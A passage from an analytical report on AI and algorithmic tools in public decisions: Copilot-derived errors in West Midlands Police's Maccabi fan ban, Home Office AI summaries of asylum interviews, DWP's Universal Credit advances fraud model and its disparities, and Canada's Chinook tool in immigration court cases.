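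Cooke assumes that both commanders already had the inaccuracies in mind when they chose their recommendation. This is reasonable for the claims in the letter of 10 October, since the gold commander wrote it six days before the group's decision. It is much less certain for the West Ham match, and Cooke offers no evidence either way. The silver commander's report contained far more material than the earlier briefings, and someone may have run the Copilot search only when he was putting the report together.

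But AI may have affected the original decision through the 10 October letter. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the letter's questionable information about Amsterdam came from an AI search. Cooke had traced only the West Ham match to Copilot, but the committee reported a month later and had seen further confidential evidence. The AI material was sent in response to a direct request for better reasons, and it reached the group's chair in time to affect the decision.

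The committee does not specify which claims came from AI. It gives three examples of questionable information in the letter: that 2,000 Dutch police were deployed, that people were thrown into the river and that the disorder targeted Muslim communities. The figure of 2,000 probably did not come from AI, because the force's records attribute it to the Dutch commanders. If Copilot supplied either of the other two claims, some of the force's most damaging material about Maccabi's fans came from AI.

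Even so, the ban would probably have happened without Copilot. The force already preferred a match without away fans when the chair asked for a clearer rationale on 9 October. The national police unit for football had told the Home Office the day before that this was the "working assumption" and that it suspected this would be the outcome. The police also had the Dutch remark about never wanting Maccabi back, the intelligence about local threats and their memory of the Legia Warsaw match.

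The group was also in a poor position to resist the police recommendation. Cooke noted the unusually large number of police representatives at its meetings and their seniority. He concluded that the force argued so strongly that members had "little or no option" but to agree. In the committee's view, members accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that they had to ask for more afterwards. They deferred so readily that they would probably have agreed even if the letter of 10 October had been accurate, although the "challenge" the chair mentioned shows that some people had doubts.

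The written report came early enough that it could have affected later events. If it had been accurate, the group would have had better grounds to lift the ban on 24 October. Even then, the invented match probably mattered little, because the sentence Cooke quotes mentions no trouble at it. The false claims about Amsterdam were much more relevant to the risk. An officer told the inspectors that the force also based its main media messages on the report, so its errors reached the public.

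### Seven other errors

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report but did not present the list as complete. He connected only the first to AI.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
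| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The force had combined several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted Muslim and pro-Palestinian individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre, while most Muslim neighbourhoods are outside it |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
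| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one alleged assault on one driver, and people had damaged other vehicles |
| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

People can make all of these mistakes without AI. The figure of 5,000 officers looks like a misunderstanding of what the Dutch commanders said about Paris, and Guildford later called it a "professional assumption". Some of the other claims may have come from Copilot, given what the committee learned about the Amsterdam material. But the published findings do not show how many of the eight errors began with AI.

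Cooke's main explanation was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits an existing view. The pattern of errors supports this, because the seven claims about Amsterdam all exaggerate the disorder there and most blame Maccabi's fans. Honest mistakes and random hallucinations would be more likely to include some that made the fans look better.

According to Cooke, the force had assessed official Dutch reports that correctly recorded the canal incident, in which a Maccabi fan went into the water. The force's own report nevertheless said that innocent members of the public had gone into the water and that Maccabi fans were the attackers. Whether or not Copilot first suggested this version, the force could have used the Dutch reports to correct it.

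The force also heard one-sided views. It consulted a national Jewish security charity, the Community Security Trust, whose representative warned that he did not speak for Birmingham's Jewish community. It consulted local Jewish representatives only after it had recommended the ban. The Home Affairs Committee agreed with Cooke about confirmation bias and went further, finding that "evidence was selected partially in order to justify the ban".

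Copilot may have contributed to the errors even if confirmation bias did too. If an officer who already considered the fans dangerous asked Copilot for examples of their violence, its answers would tend to be about violence. Officers expecting such answers would have had less reason to check them. Copilot could then have supplied some of the false claims, and the officers' expectations would explain why those claims stayed in the report. The prompt would help show whether this happened. Investigators could also rerun it with the name of another club that had been involved in disorder, to see whether Copilot exaggerated as much.

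Two councillors who had campaigned against the match may also have influenced the group. They attended its first meeting as members. One called some Maccabi fans "thugs", and the other passed on his community's view that the match should not go ahead. The committee could neither establish nor rule out that political pressure caused the ban. Cooke found no sign that political interference or antisemitism had influenced individual officers.

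Ordinary checks could have caught the errors whatever their source. Some of the information in the report had never passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing it.

### The misconduct investigation and new rules on AI

Guildford retired in January 2026 and received £57,800 on his departure, according to the Coventry Observer (2026). The police watchdog, the IOPC, began its investigation on 19 January. The IOPC (2026) said the force had voluntarily referred a senior officer and a staff member to it that day over the use of AI.

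By 26 August the investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. They were investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, the most serious category, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The notices telling them this are an early step, and the IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

Several people allegedly share responsibility for the report. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The senior officer, who led the work on the report, allegedly failed to make sure it was accurate. Guildford may have failed to scrutinise such an influential document properly. As in the humanities grants case, responsibility does not depend on proof that the errors caused the ban.

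West Midlands Police suspended its use of Copilot, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), an article on the inspectorate's final report. The inspectors recommended in that report, published in September, that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, update its intelligence guidance to cover AI. They also want chief constables to put strong quality checks on intelligence and risk assessments prepared with AI.

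The inspectors called for new guidance for safety groups by the end of 2026. Members and event organisers would have to declare any use of AI, and a person would always have to verify its output. With a declaration, the Birmingham group would have known to look harder at the report. But a declaration relies on the person who used the tool to make it, and in this case the use was unauthorised and senior officers did not hear about it at first. Checks that apply only to AI-assisted work would also miss mistakes such as the figure of 5,000 officers, which the force seems to have produced without Copilot.

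## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, decides whether people who claim asylum in the United Kingdom can stay as refugees. A wrong refusal can send someone back to a country where they face torture. Caseworkers have two internal AI assistants, one that summarises an applicant's interview and one that answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country. Unlike West Midlands Police, which denied using AI until an inspection showed otherwise, the Home Office announced these tools and published the results of trials. Overseers therefore know that caseworkers use the tools, but they know much less about what the tools wrote in any particular case.

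### Where the tools enter a decision

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers for the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, describes how the Home Office handles an asylum claim. After an initial screening, the applicant explains in a long interview why they fear going home. The Home Office usually records and transcribes the interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The applicant or their lawyer can have a copy. A caseworker, who may not have conducted the interview, then decides the claim in writing. Applicants can usually appeal a refusal to a tribunal.

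The caseworker has to answer two legal questions. The first is whether the applicant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that makes them fear persecution. The second is whether there is a reasonable likelihood that they would be persecuted if they returned. The first answer depends heavily on the interview. For the second, caseworkers also use the Home Office's notes on each country.

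The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the interview transcript into a short document for the caseworker. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chatbot that finds and summarises the country notes, and caseworkers use it both before the interview and while writing the decision. An error in an interview summary can hide a fact about one applicant, but if the chatbot repeats an error about a country, it could affect every applicant from that country.

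All caseworkers have had the policy search tool since July 2025. The summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by Alex Norris, then the minister for asylum. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the result of a six-month investigation, identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The Home Office does not tell applicants about the summaries. It explained in reply to a freedom of information request that a summary is an extra aid and that the caseworker must still review the full transcript. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026 that applicants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI.

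### The official evaluation

The main evidence on how well the tools work is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which describes small pilots in 2024. In each pilot, some caseworkers used the tool and a comparison group did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
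| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The Home Office chose two offices for each pilot because they were available, and it does not report assigning caseworkers to the groups at random. Some of the difference in speed may therefore come from differences between the caseworkers or their cases. Caseworkers also recorded their own information.

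AI summaries cut the time spent reading transcripts by 23 minutes, or 32 percent, which implies that the task took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The policy search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes while the caseworker wrote the decision.

Caseworkers had mixed views of the summaries. In the survey, 77 percent said a summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it gave the right amount of information. According to the evaluation, 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the 26 survey replies, it is six people. Some caseworkers complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

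79 percent of respondents were confident in the policy search tool's accuracy, and 5 percent, or two people, were not. These figures do not measure accuracy, because a caseworker who never checks the tool's answers against the country notes has no reason to lose confidence in it.

The Home Office checked the quality of a small selection of decisions from each group and recorded the results in Calibre, its quality assurance system. The reviewers upheld a similar proportion in both groups, and none of the problems they recorded related to the tools. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions reviewed or the proportions upheld. If one decision in ten had failed, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 7 percentage points between the groups, even if reviewers had checked all 429 cases logged in the summary pilot. The check could therefore have missed a sizeable effect.

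A more serious limitation is that technical specialists read every interview summary before caseworkers could use it. They removed the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The quality check therefore compared decisions made using approved summaries with decisions made without summaries. It could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a summary the specialists would have rejected, which can happen now that specialists no longer read every one.

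Removing the faulty summaries may also have left the tool with easier cases. If long or confusing interviews produced more faulty summaries, the group using the tool lost some of its hardest cases, while the comparison group kept similar ones. That could have exaggerated both the time saved and the quality of the decisions. The evaluation does not describe the removed cases, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

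The pilot offers little evidence on whether errors affect some applicants more than others. Outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups for the most common nationality, but the Home Office acknowledged it had too few cases to test every characteristic. It did not report how errors varied with the applicant's language or the complexity of the interview.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that a model may misinterpret people whose first language is not English when it summarises their interviews. The legal opinion cites research finding that language models can overlook the middle of a long text, miss what a speaker implies and do worse with cultures that English-language sources rarely describe. The Home Office could start with the specialists' reviews, comparing the 9 percent of summaries that were removed with the rest by language and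 length. It could also run paired tests on transcripts that differ only in the applicant's nationality.

### How 18 wrong decisions could go unnoticed

Because the specialists removed the summaries they found faulty, the pilot could not measure how often caseworkers would have caught the errors. The following example shows how much this matters, using the pilot's 9 percent and assumed values for every other input.

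| Step | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries given to caseworkers | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Faulty summaries | 900 | 9 percent, from the pilot |
| Faults that caseworkers catch | 720 | 80 percent, assumed |
| Faulty summaries that remain | 180 | 900 − 720 |
| Wrong decisions | 18 | One in ten of the 180, assumed |

The 18 wrong decisions are 0.18 percent of the 10,000 total. If all of them are refusals, and the Home Office would otherwise have granted 45 percent of claims (also assumed), the grant rate falls to 44.82 percent. Chance alone can move the rate by about 1 percentage point in either direction, and a change in where applicants come from could move it much further.

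A randomised experiment would need about 1.2 million cases with the tool, and as many without it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of 0.18 percentage points in the grant rate. Only 62,171 cases were waiting for a first decision at the end of September 2025. If some of the errors led to wrongful grants, the drop would be even smaller.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If caseworkers caught only half of the faults, 450 faulty summaries would remain and 45 decisions would be wrong. Appeals might correct some of these decisions, but only after the applicants had spent longer without protection. An auditor would be more likely to find these cases by comparing summaries with transcripts than by looking for changes in the grant rate.

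### Checks since the rollout

The Home Office has checked a small sample of AI summaries from live use. Between April and July 2026, its specialists assessed 203 summaries and failed 45, or 22 percent. They gave 56 summaries a second review and failed 30, or 15 percent of the original sample. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that both rates are well above the 9 percent failure rate in the pilot.

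The figures are worrying, but the two sets of specialists applied different tests. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. According to Illingworth, a summary now fails if the specialist finds it unhelpful for getting to know the case or scores it 2 or below for factual consistency. A summary can therefore fail without containing an error. The specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score for this does not by itself fail the summary. They may still fail some of these summaries as unhelpful, but the published rate does not show how often important facts are missing.

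Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3 percent of the summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed the total, so the estimate assumes about 17,500 cases a month for four months. The tool was operational for only about three of those months, which would raise the share to about 0.4 percent. A sample this small can give a useful overall error rate if it is random, but it cannot protect the applicants whose summaries nobody checks.

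Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. At the pilot's error rate, even 10,000 summaries would include 900 faulty ones. Caseworkers are either missing most of the faults, which could then affect decisions on applicants' claims, or correcting them without reporting them.

The Home Office has not published a measured error rate for the policy search tool. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but by August Turley had confirmed that testing had stopped.

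It is also unclear whether the tools have sped up asylum decisions overall. Open Rights Group found that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 percent. Staffing or the mix of cases could explain the slowdown, so these figures do not show that the tools caused it.

### The duty to tell applicants

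The barristers completed their opinion in February 2026 and Open Rights Group published it in March. They concluded that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants that it uses AI in their claims, explain how, and give them the summaries. They considered the failure to tell applicants "likely to be unlawful". The barristers wrote the opinion for a campaigning organisation, using public information, and it is not a court ruling.

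The best argument for giving applicants the summaries is that they know what they said. A caseworker has to read the whole transcript to find what a summary leaves out, but the applicant might notice in minutes, perhaps with an interpreter's help. The Home Office could send the summary before deciding the claim, when a correction would still be useful. The barristers also rely on data protection law, which requires personal information to be accurate and generally lets people see and correct it. The law has an exemption for immigration control, but the barristers could not foresee how it would apply here.

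The Home Office says the caseworker reviews the full transcript anyway. Caseworkers' own notes also condense interviews, and applicants do not routinely approve those notes. But one tool now produces summaries for the whole country, so a repeated fault could affect far more people than one caseworker's habits. Applicants' corrections would help the Home Office find such a fault.

The barristers also thought that the Home Office had not made adequate inquiries into the tools' accuracy and their effect on decisions. They questioned why a tool should write a summary when it could index the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture. An index can also miss a paragraph, but it directs the caseworker to the applicant's own words.

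They did not argue that every use of AI in asylum cases is unlawful. On the information available, they did not think that caseworkers were handing their decisions over to the tools. They also accepted that evidence would not be overlooked if the caseworker properly considered all of the original material.

Much therefore depends on whether caseworkers read the transcripts. Norris described the summary tool as "an aid to case working" and told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. After the opinion appeared, a Home Office spokesperson said that "AI will not decide asylum claims", as Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* reports. But the barristers asked how the tools save time if caseworkers must read everything carefully.

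Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This is too strong, because knowing the outline of a story can help someone read the full version faster. A caseworker returning to an interview after several weeks might benefit from a reminder. Still, a 32 percent cut in reading time is large for a summary with no page references, and some caseworkers may well be skipping parts of the transcript.

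The department's routine quality checks assess whether caseworkers considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. According to Illingworth, the checks do not cover the summaries. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) says that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the original material. This is compatible with Norris's answer, since a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line.

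### What an applicant's lawyer would need to show

Suppose an applicant said, on page 37 of his transcript, that after he fled, police came to his house and arrested his brother. The AI summary leaves this out. The refusal letter then states that nothing suggests the authorities are looking for him.

To prove that an AI summary caused the refusal, the applicant's lawyer would first have to show that the caseworker used one. The national rollout makes this likely but does not prove it in a particular case. The lawyer could request the summary under data protection law and compare it with the transcript. If the refusal letter repeats the summary's wording and leaves out the same information, that is good evidence that the caseworker relied on it.

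But the caseworker might have read page 37 and disbelieved the account of the arrest. If so, he should have given his reasons in the letter, and their absence suggests that he never considered the arrest. A record of whether he opened the transcript, and for how long, would help establish whether he read it. The barristers wanted an audit trail showing that caseworkers had considered the original material, and were not satisfied that the Home Office had an adequate one.

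The lawyer would also have to consider what the caseworker would otherwise have decided. As in the invented benefits case, the lawyer would do better to compare the decision with one based on a correct summary than with one made without any summary. Even with a correct summary, the caseworker might have refused the claim for another reason, such as a finding that the applicant could live safely in another part of his country.

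The applicant may be able to win without proving any of this. A court can overturn a refusal because the caseworker overlooked important evidence, whatever the reason. The barristers note that courts expect asylum decisions to show that the caseworker properly considered every point in the applicant's favour. On appeal, a tribunal judge can consider the evidence about the brother afresh. Neither route requires anyone to examine the AI summary.

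If the lawyer argues instead that the Home Office acted unfairly by hiding the summary, causation matters less. An English court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the unfairness. The lawyer therefore needs to show that a chance to correct the summary could realistically have changed the decision, but not that it would have.

### Disclosure and a possible inspection

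No court appears to have ruled on either tool yet. Most of what outsiders have learned since the pilots comes from Parliament and freedom of information requests. The MPs Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer put eleven written questions to ministers for Open Rights Group's investigation, which also drew on two ministerial letters and ten information requests. The Home Office refused five of those requests because answering them would cost too much.

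The answers included the error rates in live use and the criteria for failing a summary. The Home Office has still not released the model's prompt for summarising interviews, citing cyber security and the risk of abuse. The barristers found this hard to understand. The prompt could show, for example, whether the tool looks for inconsistencies in an applicant's story as well as supporting facts.

The Home Office has released only redacted versions of its data protection assessments. In 2025 it refused to give the campaign group Foxglove its assessment of how the summary tool might affect different groups, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. Neither tool is on the UK's public register of algorithmic tools, although the department says it is completing its entries retrospectively.

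The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office's work, may now investigate the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report in WIRED magazine that the inspector asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections. The inspector would not confirm any inspection topics, but pointed to an earlier finding that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

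## Tools that sort benefit claims and visa applications for officials

An interview summary affects what an official reads about a case, while a triage tool is used earlier to determine which cases an official examines, how closely or in what order. The official then decides each one. Benefit agencies use triage to look for fraud, and immigration departments use it to separate routine applications from difficult ones. The tool can leave people worse off even if they eventually get the right decision.

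### Harm without a wrong decision

Suppose 20,000 people ask a benefits agency for an urgent payment and all are entitled to it. Half are private tenants and half are council tenants. A triage tool flags 2 percent of the private tenants and 6 percent of the council tenants, and officials take ten days to check each flagged request before paying it. As a result, 600 council tenants wait ten days for their money, compared with 200 private tenants. An auditor who looked only at final decisions would find no errors and no difference between the groups, because the agency paid everyone.

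A ten-day wait can be long enough for someone to miss the rent. The harm is greater if the agency suspends a benefit that someone already lives on, because that person may have no income until an official clears the claim. The review itself can also be distressing. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026), a claimant says that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry that pays most British benefits, "destroyed" her life. The department had repeatedly reviewed her claim despite knowing her history of suicidal thoughts. Reviews can cause distress however a department selects the claims, but a tool that selects them affects who bears that risk. DWP is now testing an AI model to select claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

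### A fraud model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for a repayable advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) once required everyone who asked for an advance to attend a face-to-face appointment first. After it allowed online applications, auditors found suspected fraud of £98 million to £147 million in about 18 months, as Trendall (2026) recounts in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The department introduced several new controls, including a machine-learning model in 2021.

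DWP's model learned from the outcomes of past requests for Universal Credit advances, and it estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an official, who approves or declines them. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in the UK's public register of algorithmic tools, the official sees no risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral. The department also sends officials some requests that the model did not flag.

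These precautions should reduce automation bias, since nobody can defer to a score they have not seen. They also make detection harder, because neither the claimant nor the official knows whether the model picked a particular request. Questioning the official under oath, which worked in the humanities grants case, would therefore reveal little.

Outsiders learned about the model slowly. *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, from the legal charity Public Law Project, describes many freedom of information requests that failed to produce details. In July 2022, the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, then confirmed the use of machine learning. Public Law Project later obtained an 11-page "fairness analysis" that the department had carried out in February 2024.

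The analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model flagged and in what happened afterwards. But officials had redacted the details. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that readers could not tell which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly, how it treated different nationalities, or whether disabled people were more or less likely than others to face a mistaken check. Officials said the redactions were meant to stop people gaming the system.

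The department argued that the differences raised no "immediate concerns" of unfair treatment, because a human always makes the decision. It gave the same assurance about race, sex and other characteristics that it had not analysed. A careful official can prevent a wrong refusal but not the delay, which begins as soon as the model flags the request.

### The disparities published in 2025

In July 2025 the DWP released a fuller analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering the year to March 2025. It disclosed much of what the earlier release had redacted, which makes those redactions harder to justify.

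The analysis compares groups using relative likelihoods. If the model flags 10 in every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and 20 in every 1,000 from other nationals, the relative likelihood for other nationals is 20 ÷ 10 = 2. DWP also compares how often officials refused the advance after a flag. It regards figures between 0.80 and 1.25 as too close to 1 to be "notable".

| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of a flag | Relative likelihood that a flag led to refusal |
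|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

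The figure of 49.24 is less alarming than it looks, because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1 percent of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 matters more. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as the comparison group, but officials were much less likely to refuse them.

Per 1,000 requests, the model flagged more than twice as many non-UK nationals as UK nationals. Flags led to refusal about as often in both groups, so more than twice as many non-UK nationals per 1,000 went through a check and then got their money. The similar refusal rates may make the model seem fair despite this difference.

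The model flagged couples almost as often as single people, but a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to lead to refusal. Couples therefore went through far more unnecessary checks for each refusal. This result still counts as "good" under DWP's test, which requires only that both figures for a group be above 1 or both be below it.

Refusals are also an imperfect measure of fraud. DWP counts a flag as correct whenever the official refuses the advance, so flagging an honest claimant who could not produce a document in time might count as a success. If officials treat one group more harshly, the model's flags for that group will look more accurate. The model also learns from past outcomes, so it could reproduce the officials' bias.

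The department still could not test for differences by race or sex, because fewer than the 70 percent of flagged claimants it requires had answered its optional equality questions. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept using the model, but promised to retrain it to reduce the differences by age and nationality. The department argued that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so the model may flag a group more often because criminals pose as its members. This is plausible, but honest members of the group still face the extra checks.

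Its best argument is that approved requests that had been flagged had a median delay of only one day, compared with none for requests that no fraud control had flagged. If this is typical, most eligible people lose little, and far less than if everyone had to attend an appointment. But the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were, and those would do the most damage to someone with no money for food.

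The model's savings also appear modest. According to figures Trendall obtained from a DWP letter to MPs, it directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone.

In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. Its report, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), says that classified information from DWP had satisfied the watchdog that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". But a model can flag non-UK nationals more often without using their nationality if it uses a factor that differs between the groups, such as how long a person has had a British bank account. The watchdog also concluded that EU citizens faced no greater risk of disadvantage, but outsiders cannot check this against the classified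 data. DWP also withholds details in 17 fields of the model's register entry, including some on the training data.

### Errors among the requests that nobody checks

A fraud model's mistakes are easiest to find among the requests it flags, because officials examine those. If it passes a fraudulent request, the agency may pay the money and never find out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the true answer, or "label", is available only for cases that someone selected for checking.

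Suppose two groups of claimants each submit 10,000 requests, of which 100 are fraudulent. A tool flags 1,000 requests from the first group and 3,000 from the second, and does no better than chance within each group. Officials who check the flagged requests will find about 10 frauds in the first group and 30 in the second. If the agency assumes the unchecked requests were honest, the second group will appear in its records to commit three times as much fraud. A new model trained on those records would flag that group even more.

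DWP partly solves this by sending officials a random sample of the requests that the model rated low risk. It combines these with a random sample of high-risk requests and finds that officials refuse flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in the combined sample.

This result allows a rough estimate of how much the model misses. DWP says it combines the two samples "in equal proportions". If half of the combined sample were flagged requests, and DWP did not adjust for this, the ratio could not exceed 2. Because the ratio is 2.9, the sample presumably represents all the requests the model scored. DWP withholds the share of requests that the model flags. If it were 5 percent, flagged requests would account for 2.9 × 5 = 14.5 percent of all the requests that officials would refuse if they checked everything. The other 85.5 percent would be among the requests the model passed, although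 other fraud controls might catch some of them.

The 2025 analysis does not give the low-risk sample's results for each group, so it cannot show whether the model misses fraud in groups it seldom flags, such as people who report an illness. Estimates of total fraud on advances in 2024–25 also vary widely, from £0 to £60 million. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a summary of a letter to MPs, attributes this partly to the lack of a formal programme of random checks to measure such fraud. A later section covers audits that use random checks.

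The problem is harder with visa decisions, because an officer who refuses a student on the grounds that she might overstay never learns whether she would have gone home.

### Canada's Chinook spreadsheets

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), automates some of its triage. In an answer to Parliament published by openparliament.ca (2024), the government said its systems approve some routine applications, sort others and flag possible risks for officers to investigate. *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, by Toronto immigration lawyer Pushkar Prehar, describes a departmental chart with three levels of complexity. The system appears to approve the eligibility of low-complexity applicants automatically, while officers review the others. Prehar says the basis for the levels is unknown.

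Officers also process applications in bulk with Chinook, a simpler tool based on Microsoft Excel. It displays information from GCMS, the department's main case system, in a more convenient form. Karas and Asadi (2026) explain in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* why the government does not call it AI. According to IRCC, Chinook uses no AI to make decisions, contains no decision-making algorithms and does not recommend outcomes.

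Chinook is still a useful case because it puts officers in much the same position as an AI assistant would. One part arranges facts about applicants, such as age and marital status, in columns. Another offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. An officer in a hurry could rely on the columns without opening the application, then choose a standard reason that does not fit it.

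In January 2022 an MP asked why refusal rates for study permits had risen significantly since Chinook was introduced in March 2018 (openparliament.ca, 2022). The timing alone does not show that Chinook caused the rise, because the applicants or the department's policies may have changed over the same period. Testing for an effect would require comparing similar applications that officers handled with and without the tool.

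### The working notes that IRCC did not keep

Applicants who challenge a refusal in Canada's Federal Court receive a certified tribunal record, similar to the administrative record in American cases. In *Ocran v Canada* (2022), a dispute over a study permit, this record did not include the Chinook spreadsheet because IRCC had not kept it. IRCC submitted an affidavit on whether this made the record deficient. The court dismissed the case on other grounds and left that question open, as Prehar recounts.

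The court returned to the question in *Mehrara v Canada* (2024), a case about a study permit application by a woman from Iran. Justice Battista found that GCMS also held everything in the spreadsheets except the officers' working notes. If an officer did not copy a note into GCMS, deleting the spreadsheet destroyed the only copy. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* analyses the judgment in detail.

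The judge did not think the applicants needed the notes. He wrote that a court reviews the officer's stated reasons, and that an officer's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all". This approach is sensible for deciding whether the reasons are sound, but it does not help anyone find out how the tool affected the decision. A note made while the officer was looking at the spreadsheet might show, for example, that she never opened the applicant's study plan.

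Chinook can also display "risk indicators", which come partly from another unit's analysis of trends in past applications. The applicants feared that these could introduce bias. The judge accepted that this concern was legitimate in general, but the case notes showed no indicator on the applicants' file, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were. The Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA) points out that the judge left open the possibility of a different result where risk indicators are present. He also warned that systematically deleting the tool's material "may not reflect best practice". The section on logs discusses what agencies should keep and for how long.

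### How Canadian judges treat assisted decisions

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, applied for a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators in Canada. An officer refused him in March 2022, writing that his projected revenues were speculative, that he had no evidence of clients, and that he had not budgeted for industrial premises. Haghshenas argued that Chinook was AI and that its use had made the process unfair.

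The Federal Court (2023) rejected this in *Haghshenas v Canada*. Justice Brown accepted that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence", although the government says that Chinook is not artificial intelligence. But an officer had made the decision, and the judge held that it should be reviewed for reasonableness, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". He added that any other approach "would elevate process over substance". He also dismissed a complaint about a delay of nearly five months, because delay does not entitle an applicant to a remedy. A person harmed only by slower processing would therefore get little help from this ruling.

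The judgment is a limited guide to AI because, according to Prehar, nobody had explained to the court how Chinook worked. Later judges took more interest in what the tool might have done. In *Raja v Canada* (2023), the applicant argued that Chinook let officers produce notes too quickly for a proper assessment. He lost because he had no evidence that the tool had caused the officer to leave out anything important.

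Other applicants won by challenging the officers' reasons. In *Safarian v Canada* (2023), the officer had used standard wording that seemed to come from Chinook, and the court found the reasons illogical. In *Khosravi v Canada* (2023), the officer had not engaged with a student's explanation of her plans. Justice Grammond did not know whether Chinook was responsible, but wrote that a refusal "may well be unreasonable" if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application. Mehrara also won, because the officer had doubted her career plan without addressing the detailed evidence for it.

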